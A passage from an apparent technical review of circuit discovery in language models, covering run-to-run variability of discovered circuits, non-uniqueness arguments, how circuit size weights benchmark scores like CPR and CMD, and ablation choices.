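The transfer tests provide separate evidence because they don't depend on how similar the edges look. If two versions of a task used the same mechanism and EAP-IG just picked different edges to represent it, each circuit should work on the other's prompts. In Rai and colleagues' experiment, that happened for fewer than a third of the pairs. Some of the failures are probably noise from the discovery prompts, and others come from circuits too small for the harder version. But a drop from 0.93 to 0.27 is too large to be noise, and the steady decline with distance between list positions looks like a property of the model.

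The evidence for noise is strongest where the template stays the same. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the bootstrap replaced about 4 edges in 20, and edges with nearly equal scores at the cut-off would be enough to cause that. More prompts should reduce this change. A direct test would plot the Jaccard index against the number of prompts, with one curve for pairs of prompt sets from the same template and another for pairs from different templates. Both curves would climb towards 1 if the changes were only sampling noise, but the curve for different templates would level off below 1 if the model used different circuits for different templates.

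More prompts can also give a false sense of agreement. With a large set of mixed templates, the circuit stabilizes because the mix of templates does, and its edges then depend on the proportion of each template. Even with unlimited prompts and the same method, Conmy and colleagues' single IOI template and Bhaskar and colleagues' 30 templates could produce different circuits, and each team would find its own circuit perfectly stable.

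## Seeds, search order and different circuits that perform alike

Even with the same prompts, a rerun can produce a different circuit if the search involves random or arbitrary choices. The number of such choices varies a lot between methods.

### Where the randomness enters

Learned masks depend on chance the most. DiscoGP, a mask method that Yu and colleagues published in 2025, gives each edge a trainable number l. At every training step, an edge is open if

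l + noise > 0

where the noise is a new random draw. The draws follow a distribution that opens the edge with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−l)), which is 50% when l is 0 and 88% when l is 2. The starting values of l are random as well. Edge Pruning also combines random starting values with random draws for each edge. When two edges carry the same information, the penalty on size pushes one of them shut, and a few early draws could decide which one remains.

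ACDC draws no random numbers, but it does need a chosen order for visiting the heads within a layer. Those heads run in parallel, so no order is more natural than another. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024), which builds on ACDC's code, describes this order's effect on performance as significant. The default order is also unclear, because Conmy and colleagues write that they went from higher- to lower-numbered heads, while *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes ACDC's default as the reverse.

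The only random element in EAP is the data. Chen and colleagues had to change the names in the IOI prompts to get different circuits from it. Some papers also use "seed" for the choice of data. In the experiments of Mahale and *CircuitSteer*, for example, the seed selects the example prompts, so their results across seeds show the effect of changing the data, not how much a search varies on fixed prompts.

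### Twenty random starts

Chen and colleagues ran DiscoGP 20 times on IOI in GPT-2 small, changing only the random start. They tested each circuit with all edges outside it set to zero and counted an answer as correct if the right name was more likely than the wrong one. The circuits averaged 987 edges, about 3% of the model's edges, and 99.95% accuracy. Of the 6,560 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 20 appeared in all 20.

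They argue that search noise can't explain such a small intersection, and that the runs are finding different mechanisms. But an intersection can't grow as runs are added, and with a noisy search it will nearly always shrink. Suppose a task had one true circuit of 100 edges and each run independently found each edge with 90% probability. Any two runs would share about 81 of these edges, but only about 12 would appear in all 20 runs, because 0.9^20 is about 0.12. The union grows at the same time, so the ratio of intersection to union falls even faster.

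If each of the 20 runs picked 987 edges at random, the expected number of edges common to all of them would be about 10^(−26) instead of 20, and the union would have about 15,000 edges instead of 6,560. The runs clearly select some edges more often than others, though they vary much more than in the example with a 90% success rate.

Overlap between pairs of circuits is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on the number of runs. For two ordinary DiscoGP runs on IOI, the Jaccard index was 0.185. If both circuits have 987 edges, they share about 308, compared with 30 expected by chance. On eight other prompt sets, covering grammar and completing Python documentation, the index ranged from 0.197 to 0.264.

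Chen and colleagues also varied the head order in ACDC and the random seed in Edge Pruning. The table shows their IOI results.

| Method and what varied | Average edges | Edges in every run | Edges in any run | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoGP, random start | 987 | 20 | 6,560 | 99.95% |
| ACDC, head order, corrupted values as ablation | 353 | 174 | 608 | 90.75% |
| ACDC, head order, zeros as ablation | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 87.50% |
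| Edge Pruning, seed, trained to match all outputs | 499 | 226 | 787 | 96.95% |
| Edge Pruning, seed, trained on the answer only | 320 | 35 | 644 | 98.65% |

When ACDC used corrupted values as the ablation, about half of an average circuit was present whatever the search order, compared with only 14% when it used zeros. The search order therefore affects the circuit even though ACDC is otherwise deterministic, and the size of the effect depends on the ablation.

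How closely Edge Pruning's runs agree depends on the loss. With its usual loss, the KL divergence over every possible next word, the lowest Jaccard index between any two runs was 0.340. When Chen and colleagues used a loss that depends only on the answer to the task, the lowest index fell to 0.064. They conclude that matching the whole distribution retains edges unrelated to the task, which makes the method look more consistent than it is. But fewer circuits should also meet the stricter requirement, and if so, the greater agreement is real. Both figures describe only the least similar pair of runs, so they understate how closely runs typically agree.

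### Two circuits with 4.1% overlap

The paper's best-known result comes from a search for different circuits. After DiscoGP finds one circuit, Chen and colleagues run DiscoGP again with an extra penalty for every edge in the first. For IOI, this gave two circuits with perfect accuracy, one with 1,158 edges and the other with 1,289. They share 96 of the 2,351 edges in their union, a Jaccard index of 4.1%.

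Going by the paper's edge counts, this overlap is about twice what chance would produce, though Chen and colleagues call it close to chance. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges (1,158 × 1,289 / 32,491), an index of 1.9%. The standard deviation is about 6.5 edges, so 96 shared edges is more than seven standard deviations above chance. The overlap is still very low, and lower than Hanna and colleagues often found between circuits for different tasks. But the penalty produced most of the difference, because ordinary runs had an index of 18.5%. The pair shows that circuits this different exist, but it is weak evidence of how much two ordinary runs will disagree.

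Both circuits may also depend heavily on the 96 edges they share. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit from the model and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. If those edges could do the task without the shared ones, the remaining model should have had a good chance of doing it too. Perhaps the thousands of other edges interfered, but the result gives little support to the idea of two independent mechanisms.

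The two circuits seem to differ mostly in their wiring, because they share many of the same heads and MLP blocks (Jaccard index 0.64). This overlap isn't strong evidence of a common core, since the circuits contain 68% and 73% of all components, and random sets of those sizes would have an index of about 0.54.

### A circuit with three edges

Chen and colleagues next looked for a core that every circuit needs. Eleven edges appeared in all 20 circuits from a series of runs with the overlap penalty, and these eleven alone had an accuracy above 90%. An exhaustive search within them found a three-edge circuit with an accuracy of 86.7%. It runs from the word embeddings to the first MLP block, then to head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output.

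The middle edge leads into the input that determines what the head copies. No edge leads into the inputs that determine where it attends, so with everything else at zero, the head must attend evenly to the whole sentence. Wang and colleagues, who traced the IOI circuit by hand in 2022, found that this head lowers the scores of names it attends to. In an IOI prompt, the wrong name appears twice and the right name once, so uniform attention would lower the wrong name's score more, and the circuit could get the answer by counting names. If this inference from the wiring is right, the circuit solves the task differently from the full model, where this head lowers the right name's score.

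Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. If the edges only formed a chain, removing one would have been enough to break it, so they must also affect the answer by other routes. When Chen and colleagues barred DiscoGP from using any of the three, it could no longer find an IOI circuit with an accuracy above 80% unless they split IOI by the order of the names and searched for each order separately. So these edges seem indispensable only when one circuit has to cover both orders. Franco and colleagues found that the model handles the two orders with different circuits.

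### Different edges, similar accuracy

Bayat Makou and colleagues investigated whether circuits with different edges also do different things. In their main task, the model had to copy a word from a random sequence. The prompt contains five words, a target word and ten distractors, then repeats the first five words, and the model has to produce the target. They divided the vocabulary into four bands by word frequency in the training data, so they could change the words without changing the task. They also matched the bands for word length and added a control set with a natural mix of frequencies.

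They ran ACDC on these five conditions in five Pythia models, with three draws per condition, which gave 75 circuits. Each draw used new words and sequences, so it is more like a redrawn prompt set than a new seed. The table shows the Jaccard index between circuits from the same band and between circuits from different bands, along with accuracy on the band used for discovery and on the others. The chance column is calculated from the average circuit size.

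| Model | Edges kept | Jaccard, same band | Jaccard, different bands | Jaccard by chance | Accuracy, own band | Accuracy, other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

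Changing the frequency band altered the edges only slightly more than a new draw from the same band did. Circuits' accuracy on new draws from the same band was also 99.0–101.7% of the original. This held in Pythia-1.4B even though only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three draws.

The averages don't show one large failure. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, but circuits found on common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for rarer words being larger and containing most of the edges in the circuits for common words. When they repeated the study on subject-verb agreement, the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models the imbalance went the other way.

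To test what the differing edges contribute, they started with the edges common to all five conditions, added the rest of one band's circuit, and measured the gain in accuracy. The gain on other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the circuit's own band. They describe the added edges as specific to one band, but this is probably too narrow, because the gains on the circuit's own band (0.12, 0.30, 0.45, 0.51 and 0.76 in the five models) exactly match the reported differences between the common core and the full circuit. So the added edges probably included those shared by two, three or four bands, and the 81–97% measures how well whole circuits transfer.

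The conditions share a core of edges that is larger than their strict intersection. Edges common to all five conditions reached 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. Edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70M. About 90% of the edges found in only one condition also appeared in only one of the three draws, which suggests that they are mostly noise.

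In another test, which didn't use the circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the model's internal state at the last word of one prompt and inserted it into a run on another prompt. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band. This is better evidence for a single mechanism than the transfer of circuits, because it doesn't depend on which edges ACDC happened to keep.

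They also checked that their procedure could detect different mechanisms when they exist. They trained ten small transformers on a task where the first token determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or use a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules, and in six of these, copying needed the attention heads and the table needed the MLP blocks. In all six, circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly, while circuits for different rules had an index of 0.21 and an accuracy of 58% when swapped. This shows that the procedure can detect a clean separation, but mechanisms in a pretrained model could differ much less.

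The study also could not rule out small differences between the bands, only large ones. Depending on the model, an advantage on the circuit's own band had to be at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The measured advantages were 1.6 to 2.9 points and statistically significant in all five models, though Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute them to the ablation.

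### Equal accuracy and equal answers

Two circuits can have the same accuracy and still make mistakes on different prompts. In the four larger Pythia models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78–93% of prompts, which is roughly what accuracy alone would produce. Two circuits that are each right 88% of the time and make unrelated mistakes would agree on 0.88² + 0.12², or 79%, of prompts. At 96% accuracy, they would agree on 92%.

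Mahale compared pairs of the IOI circuits described earlier, which came from many combinations of settings. The pairs agreed on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits aren't one mechanism in different forms. Many of the circuits barely work, since a third have only ten edges and accuracy at some sizes is 51%. But kappa was also below 0.05 at the sizes where accuracy reached 95%, so even fairly accurate circuits made their mistakes on different prompts.

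### The argument that circuits are not unique

These studies support two conclusions that are easy to confuse. The argument for them has four premises:

1. A circuit explains a behaviour if it is small and reproduces the behaviour when everything else is ablated.
2. In the same model, several circuits with few edges in common meet this standard for the same behaviour.
3. The standard gives no reason to prefer one of these circuits to the others.
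4. If a circuit can produce the behaviour on its own, the full model uses it to produce the behaviour.

The first three premises imply that a discovery run finds a circuit for the task without showing that it is the only one. The stronger conclusion that the model has many mechanisms for the task at once also requires the fourth. Chen and colleagues accept this conclusion and say the alternative circuits are already active when the model runs normally. Bayat Makou and colleagues say their evidence supports the claims that extraction is noisy and that several circuits are valid, but doesn't establish that the model has several independent pathways.

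The clearest evidence that several circuits can meet the standard comes from networks small enough to search completely. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and found 85 with perfect accuracy. These circuits averaged 536 interpretations each, where an interpretation is a way to label a circuit's neurons as logic gates that fits their activity. Two different algorithms also matched the network's internal states perfectly.

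The median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. This number fell when one network had to learn several logic gates, at least up to four. That is consistent with the Edge Pruning result, where circuits varied less when they had to match the full output than when they had to match only the answer. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

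These counts exaggerate the number of different mechanisms, because the circuits don't have to be minimal. If a circuit works and six other connections have no effect, including or leaving out each of those six gives 64 circuits that all count as perfect. Méloux and colleagues respond that choosing the sparsest circuit wouldn't give a unique explanation either. They acknowledge that toy networks may not represent language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why.

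Chen and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for large models. They assume that each edge adds a fixed amount to the output and sort all circuits of a given size into bins by their total effect on a set of prompts. If there are more circuits than bins, two circuits must share a bin and have nearly the same effect. If there are enough circuits per bin, two of them must also have few edges in common. The number of bins is at most

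(2sB/δ + 1)^D

where s is the number of edges in each circuit, B is the largest effect of any edge, δ is the allowed difference, and D is the number of output values to match across all prompts.

The counting shows only that two circuits in the same bin behave like each other, not that either behaves like the full model. For that, the proof relies on a separate assumption that limits how far any circuit's output can be from the model's. The number of bins also grows exponentially with the number of prompts. In the simplified graph used for the proof, GPT-2 small has 156 edges and therefore about 10^47 possible circuits. With ten bins per output value, 47 values produce as many bins as there are circuits. The usual graph has far more edges and a much looser limit, but the argument still requires edge effects to be additive, and they aren't when one edge compensates for the loss of another.

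### What might be stable after all

The Jaccard index counts every edge equally, so it is close to zero for two circuits that share the 20 edges responsible for most of their performance but differ in 900 that have almost no effect. The eleven edges that alone had an accuracy above 90% suggest that this is partly true of IOI. Weighting each edge by its effect would be more informative, although the weights would depend on the ablation.

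A circuit's core can also be stable while the rest varies. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) replies to Chen and colleagues on this point. It traces how a model comes to represent concepts such as toxicity, using learned features instead of whole heads. Across 100 prompts, the feature graphs differed at the periphery but shared a core, which was most stable for toxicity and sentiment. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) ran circuit discovery with five seeds on two protein language models. In one, ESM-3, 149 of the 180 attention heads that appeared in any of the five circuits appeared in at least four, compared with only 36% of the neurons. As with changes of prompt, circuits look more stable across seeds when researchers describe them in larger units.

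Averaging over many searches can remove much of the noise. *Certified Circuits* (2026) does this for image classifiers by repeating discovery on 1,000 versions of the dataset with random examples deleted. Across 40 seeds, the Jaccard index stayed above 0.95 even for the ten least stable of 100 image classes. This consistency doesn't rule out other circuits that work as well, since a procedure that always picks the same one of two equivalent edges would also be perfectly stable.

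Zero ablation is the main reason to doubt the premise that the full model uses every circuit that works alone. Conmy and colleagues preferred corrupted values partly because zeros can put a model in a state far from any it would normally reach. A circuit may then succeed in a way the model doesn't normally use, and the three-edge circuit looks like an example. DiscoGP tests its circuits with zeros, and ACDC's circuits varied far more with zeros than with corrupted values. But zeros can't explain all of the variation, because Edge Pruning uses corrupted values and still had an index as low as 0.064.

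The evidence therefore seems to support the conclusion that different searches find different circuits that pass the same test, but not that the model runs many separate mechanisms. Different circuits may even have the same explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation as a human-readable description that reproduces a circuit's behaviour within a set error, and shows that such a description doesn't determine which circuit it came from.

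### What this means for comparing methods

Reruns of a method can produce circuits with similar scores but different edges. In the 20 ordinary DiscoGP runs on IOI, even the worst circuit was 99.7% accurate.

Conmy and colleagues graded ACDC by how many edges of a hand-made circuit it recovered. Grading methods this way is also harder when edges change from run to run. If several circuits work, a method can find a valid one and still score low because it differs from the hand-made circuit. Agreement with the hand-made circuit may then partly reflect whether the two searches used the same ablation and measure of success.

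Scores vary more between runs on some tasks than on others. In one of the grammar tasks, the model must continue a phrase such as "this unemployed" with "child" instead of "children". Chen and colleagues report an average accuracy of 95% over 20 ordinary DiscoGP runs, but the worst run had 84%. If each method is run only once on that task, a five-point lead could easily be due to the seed. On IOI the seed hardly affects accuracy, but so many different circuits score close to 100% that accuracy can't separate the methods there either. The comparison then depends on how small a circuit each method needs to reach that score.

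## Circuit size and the scores that average over it

A circuit that keeps all of a model's edges is perfectly faithful by definition, and one that keeps none has a faithfulness of zero. A faithfulness score therefore means little without the circuit's edge count, and a fair comparison needs circuits of the same size. Matching sizes is awkward because the methods set size in different ways.

### How each method sets the size

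ACDC controls circuit size only indirectly, through the threshold τ. Anyone who wants a circuit of 300 edges has to guess a τ and adjust it. Each guess takes a full search, because whether ACDC removes an edge depends on which edges it has already removed.

EAP and EAP-IG rank the edges once and use that ranking to build circuits of any size. Pruning can still leave a circuit smaller than requested, and a greedy search that starts from the output can miss a strong edge behind a weak one. If an edge with a score of 10 leads into a component whose only onward edge has a score of 0.1, the search can't reach the strong edge until it has added the weak one. It adds every other available edge above 0.1 first.

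*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) tried replacing greedy selection with integer programming, an optimisation technique, to find the connected set of edges with the highest total score. The resulting circuits had much higher total scores than the greedy ones but were hardly more faithful. The paper suggests that the edge scores are too inaccurate for better selection to help much. Integer programming also scales poorly with the number of edges.

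Some mask methods only penalise open edges, so the researcher learns the circuit's size when training ends. Edge Pruning instead trains towards a target size. A different size generally requires another training run, and the smaller circuit is not necessarily contained in the larger one. Bhaskar and colleagues measured 46 minutes for one run, so finding circuits of nine sizes would take about seven hours.

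### Equal thresholds, unequal sizes

Using the same threshold for two methods doesn't make their circuits the same size. ACDC's τ is a threshold on the rise in KL divergence, while a cut-off on EAP scores usually applies to a change in logit difference, so 0.05 means something different in each.

The same τ can also give different sizes within ACDC, depending on how the researcher draws the graph. If removing an edge into an attention head raises the divergence by 0.09, ACDC keeps the edge when τ is 0.0575. In the finer graph, where each head has three separate inputs, the same connection becomes three edges. If removing each one raises the divergence by 0.03, ACDC drops all three, although removing them together raises it by the same 0.09. The threshold limits the increase from each removal, not the total. A hundred removals that each raise the divergence by 0.01 would all pass, and together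 they would raise it by 1.

Even two estimates of the same quantity may need different cut-offs. Syed and colleagues plotted EAP's scores against the effects they measured by patching, and the line of best fit had a slope of 0.531. They conclude that EAP makes edges look about twice as important as they are, in which case a shared cut-off would keep more edges with EAP than with patching. But the fit was loose (R² = 0.27), and a loose fit lowers the slope even when both sets of scores are on the same scale. If this was an ordinary least-squares line, the two sets have nearly the same spread (0.531 / √0.27 = 1.02), and a shared cut-off might keep a similar number of edges with each method, many of them different ones. Syed and colleagues do show directly that EAP overestimates some of the most extreme edges.

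Matching the edge counts themselves is safer. For their baseline, Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each ACDC circuit with 100 random edge sets of the same size. This shows whether a circuit does better than its size alone would explain, which matters for a circuit that keeps 30.9% of Pythia-70M.

### Two curves that cross

Researchers who match circuit sizes still have to choose which size to compare at. The table shows invented faithfulness curves for two methods. Method A quickly finds a few important edges and then improves slowly. Method B does badly with few edges but comes close to the full model once it has enough.

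| Circuit size | Faithfulness, method A | Faithfulness, method B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.00 | A |
| 0.2% | 0.25 | 0.02 | A |
| 0.5% | 0.50 | 0.10 | A |
| 1% | 0.70 | 0.30 | A |
| 2% | 0.78 | 0.60 | A |
| 5% | 0.82 | 0.85 | B |
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.94 | B |
| 20% | 0.88 | 0.97 | B |
| 50% | 0.93 | 0.99 | B |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | tie |

If the points are joined by straight lines, the curves cross at about 4.6% of the edges. A paper that compares the methods at 1% would report that A is more than twice as faithful, and one that compares them at 10% would report a clear win for B. Both results would be correct, but a reader who saw only the two headline scores might well think that one had failed to replicate.

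### MIB's two scores

MIB avoids choosing one circuit size by testing circuits of different sizes and averaging over them. For each circuit, it computes the faithfulness ratio, f, using the logit difference between the correct answer and the answer that would be correct for the counterfactual input.

The sizes are those in the table above. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used MIB. The organisers asked entrants for circuits at the nine sizes up to 50%. The tenth point is the full model, where f is always 1. Entrants could also upload one file of edge scores and let the organisers take the top edges at each size. Each size is an upper limit, so a circuit entered at 5% may contain fewer edges.

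Two integrals then summarise the curve, with k as the share of edges kept. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, write them as

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk, for k from 0 to 1

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1. Only ten points on the curve are measured, so the area under it is estimated with the trapezoidal rule, which joins the points with straight lines and adds up the strips underneath. Each strip's area is its width times the average of the heights at its two ends. For method A between 20% and 50%, that is 0.30 × (0.88 + 0.93) / 2, or about 0.27.

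Arad and colleagues recommend CPR for finding the parts that make a model perform a task well, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task, including unwanted behaviour. The scores differ when a circuit overshoots the full model. If a circuit's output favours the right answer twice as strongly as the full model's does, the circuit scores 2 on CPR but no better on CMD than a circuit that does nothing.

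A method's CPR and CMD usually come from different circuits. For CPR, MIB ranks edges by their signed score, so edges that push towards the right answer come first and edges that push away from it come last. For CMD, it ranks them by absolute score. An edge with a score of −5 may therefore be among the first edges added to the CMD circuits and among the last added to the CPR circuits.

Edin and colleagues object that CMD penalizes a method for correctly finding the edges that work against the right answer. These edges have high absolute scores, so they enter the CMD circuits early and lower f. The objection is sound for small circuits. But in larger circuits, leaving these edges out makes the circuit overshoot the full model, which CMD also penalizes. At those sizes, a method with good scores should benefit from including them, if it also includes the edges they counteract.

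### Counting nodes and edges on one axis

Some methods select whole components instead of edges, and a few select single dimensions of a component's output. To plot them all on the same size axis, MIB uses a weighted edge count. As Arad and colleagues explain, including a component counts as including all its outgoing edges, and including part of its output counts as including the same part of each edge:

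size = Σ (dimensions of the sender kept / all dimensions of the sender)

The sum includes every edge in the circuit, and an ordinary edge in an edge circuit counts as 1. Dividing the sum by the number of edges in the model gives a percentage.

In GPT-2 small, some components count for far more edges than others. A head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges: three to each head in later layers, one to each MLP block, and one to the final output. A head in the last layer has only two, one to the last MLP block and one to the output. If a circuit keeps 10 of the first-layer head's 768 dimensions, they count as 409 × 10 / 768, or about 5.3 edges.

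A first-layer head has 409 edges, so a circuit of whole components limited to 1% of the edges, or 325, can't contain even one such head. An edge circuit of the same size can include that head's most important edge using only one of its 325 edges. Counting all 409 edges for methods that select components is accurate, even if it looks harsh, because those methods keep every edge whether or not it helps.

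The reported edge count can also be lower than the number of edges in the tested circuit when the test is coarser than the search. In one evaluation, Bayat Makou and colleagues ablated signals by sender, which kept some edges that ACDC had not selected.

### What each size contributes

In these integrals, k is the share of edges on a linear scale, so each size counts in proportion to the width of the axis around it. The next table gives weights calculated from MIB's grid with the trapezoidal rule, not published values. The last column shows the weights on a logarithmic axis, where 1% to 10% covers the same distance as 10% to 100%.

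| Circuit size | Edges in GPT-2 small | Weight in CPR and CMD | Weight on a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 32 | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| 0.2% | 65 | 0.002 | 0.12 |
| 0.5% | 162 | 0.004 | 0.12 |
| 1% | 325 | 0.0075 | 0.10 |
| 2% | 650 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 5% | 1,625 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 10% | 3,249 | 0.075 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 6,498 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 16,246 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| 100% | 32,491 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

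Sizes from 50% to 100% make up half the axis, compared with one hundredth for sizes up to 1%. Nobody measures anything between 50% and 100%, so the area over that half depends on a straight line from the 50% circuit to the full model. As a result, the 50% circuit has a weight of 0.4, more than the 0.349 for all the smaller circuits combined, even though circuit discovery is supposed to find a small subset of the model.

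Published scores for random circuits match this arithmetic. A circuit that recovers nothing until the full model is restored has f = 0 at the first nine sizes and f = 1 at the tenth, which gives a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. For random circuits on IOI in GPT-2 small, Edin and colleagues report a CPR of 0.25, and Arad and colleagues report a CMD of 0.75. A logarithmic axis would have given a CMD of 0.95, so the published CMD confirms that the axis is linear. On this axis, a method that finds nothing gets a CPR of 0.25 rather than 0.

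Of the two invented methods, A has a CPR of 0.92 and a CMD of 0.08, while B has 0.96 and 0.04, so B wins on both. Almost all of B's lead comes from the circuits at 20% and 50%, since the differences at smaller sizes nearly cancel out. After weighting, A's lead of 0.40 at both 0.5% and 1% counts for less than 0.005 in total, while B's lead of 0.06 at 50% counts for 0.024.

A low CMD is therefore very weak evidence about small circuits. If a method's circuits fail completely at sizes up to 1% of the edges and are perfect from 2% onwards, its CMD is 0.0005 + 0.002 + 0.004 + 0.0075 = 0.014, which rounds to 0.01. In GPT-2 small, that method would not have found a working circuit with 325 edges or fewer. Another method could be perfect at every size except 50%, where it overshoots by 3.5%, and get the same 0.014. Arad and colleagues report CMD to two decimals, and on IOI in Llama-3.1 8B four methods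 share a score of 0.01, so they could be equally good at finding small circuits or completely different.

Some published circuits are smaller than the smallest size in MIB's grid, which is 0.1% of a model's edges. The two CodeLlama-13B circuits that Bhaskar and colleagues compared keep about 0.03% and 0.04%. In *Query Circuits*, 5,000 edges amount to 1.3% of those in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, so even a circuit with thousands of edges can fall in the range of sizes that contributes little to the average score.

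Another problem with CPR is that f has no upper limit. Edin and colleagues report a CPR of 3.54 for one method on IOI in Gemma-2 2B. The full model contributes 0.25 of that, so the smaller circuits must have an average faithfulness of about 4.4, weighted as in the table. On average, they favor the right answer over four times as strongly as the full model does. High faithfulness at some sizes can also hide failure at others. A method with f = 0 at sizes up to 20% and f = 1.875 at 50% would have a CPR of 1.00, the same as a method that matches the model at every size.

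The coarse grid can also overstate CMD. Suppose f is 0.8 at 20% and 1.2 at 50%. Both points are 0.2 away from 1, so the trapezoidal rule applied to those distances assigns 0.2 to every size in between. If f rose in a straight line from 0.8 to 1.2, it would pass through 1, and its average distance from 1 would be 0.1. *Query Circuits* notes that testing more sizes makes the integral more precise, but each extra size takes another evaluation and, for some mask methods, another training run.

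### Other ways to summarise a curve

A logarithmic size axis would give small circuits much more influence. Sizes up to 1% would carry a third of the weight, and the method that fails up to 1% and is perfect from 2% would have a CMD of 0.38 instead of 0.014. The change would also reverse the result for the invented methods, with a CPR of 0.70 for A and 0.59 for B. The *Area under curve* function in auto_circuit, a software library for circuit discovery, already has an option for a logarithmic size axis.

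But a logarithmic axis can't start at zero, and the starting point affects the score. If the axis began at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, and the method still failed everywhere below 1%, its CMD would rise from 0.38 to 0.54 with no change in any circuit that MIB tests. The same percentage also gives very different numbers of edges in different models. The smallest size on the grid is 32 edges in GPT-2 small but about 3,900 in CodeLlama-13B. A single edge can matter most in the smallest circuits, so their scores probably vary more from run to run, and giving them a third of the weight would bring that noise into the total.

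Publishing the full curve avoids the weighting problem. Rai and colleagues give tables at 5% of the edges and add plots of how faithfulness changes with size, so a reader can see whether 5% was a lucky choice. These plots can be hard to read when f goes far outside the normal range, and 125 of the 817 ratios in their study were below 0 or above 1. *Query Circuits* therefore plots a clipped version of the distance that CMD uses:

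score = 1 − min(|1 − f|, 1)

A circuit that matches the model scores 1, and one with f = 0.7 or f = 1.3 scores 0.7. Clipping scores at 0 stops one extreme circuit from dominating an average, but it also removes information, since f = −0.5, f = 0 and f = 3 all score 0. A curve over circuit sizes also has a disadvantage, because it doesn't give a single score for ranking methods. When two curves cross, a paper has to state which sizes its claim covers. This is inconvenient for a leaderboard, but it describes the result more accurately than an average would.

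Circuits can also be compared by fixing the faithfulness and reporting how many edges are needed to reach it. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) looked for the smallest circuit with at least 80% of the model's performance, using a binary search between one edge and 5% of the edges. A binary search tests the middle of the range, discards half and repeats, so it needs only about 11 tests for the 1,625 edges that make up 5% of GPT-2 small. This works reliably only if performance rises steadily with size. If performance reaches 80%, dips below it and recovers as edges are added, the search can miss the first crossing and report a larger circuit than necessary.

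*The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of arithmetic in language models, set a much stricter target. It started with the 100 edges that had the highest absolute scores and added 20 at a time until faithfulness was between 99% and 101%. The upper limit also rules out circuits that overshoot, which would be allowed under a minimum alone. But the procedure can't find a circuit of fewer than 100 edges, and if one step takes faithfulness from 98% to 102%, it skips the target range and keeps adding edges.

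Which method looks better can depend on the target faithfulness, just as it can depend on the circuit size. On the grid, invented method A needs 1% of the edges to reach a faithfulness of 0.70, and B needs 5%. Both need 5% to reach 0.80. To reach 0.90, A needs 50% and B only 10%. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) deals with this by reporting the size at several targets, all 85% or higher. It treats the area under the curve as a separate quantity because the area also includes circuits too unfaithful to explain the behaviour.

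The circuit size needed to reach a fixed faithfulness target can vary widely between reruns when the curve is flat. Method A's faithfulness rises only from 0.85 to 0.88 between 10% and 20% of the edges. With a target of 0.85, a new set of prompts that lowered its scores by 0.03 would double the reported size from 10% to 20%, even if the method found the same edges.

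## How the choice of ablation and score changes the result

The same circuit can get different faithfulness scores, because the score depends on what replaces the signals outside the circuit and on how researchers measure the output. Papers differ on both.

### What to put in place of a signal

Suppose an attention head sends two signals on IOI prompts. One marks John as the repeated name, and the other, which is the same on every prompt, makes the model predict a name next. Which of these signals an ablation removes depends on what it substitutes for the head's output.

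| Ablation | What replaces the head's output | What the test asks |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A list of zeros | Does the model need anything from this head? |
| Mean | The head's average output over many prompts | Does it need the part that varies between prompts? |
| Resample | The head's output on a random other prompt of the task | Can it manage with output that belongs to another prompt? |
| Counterfactual | The head's output on the paired corrupted prompt | Does it need what differs between the two prompts? |
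| Optimal | The constant that gives the lowest loss | How well can it do if this head gives no information about the prompt? |

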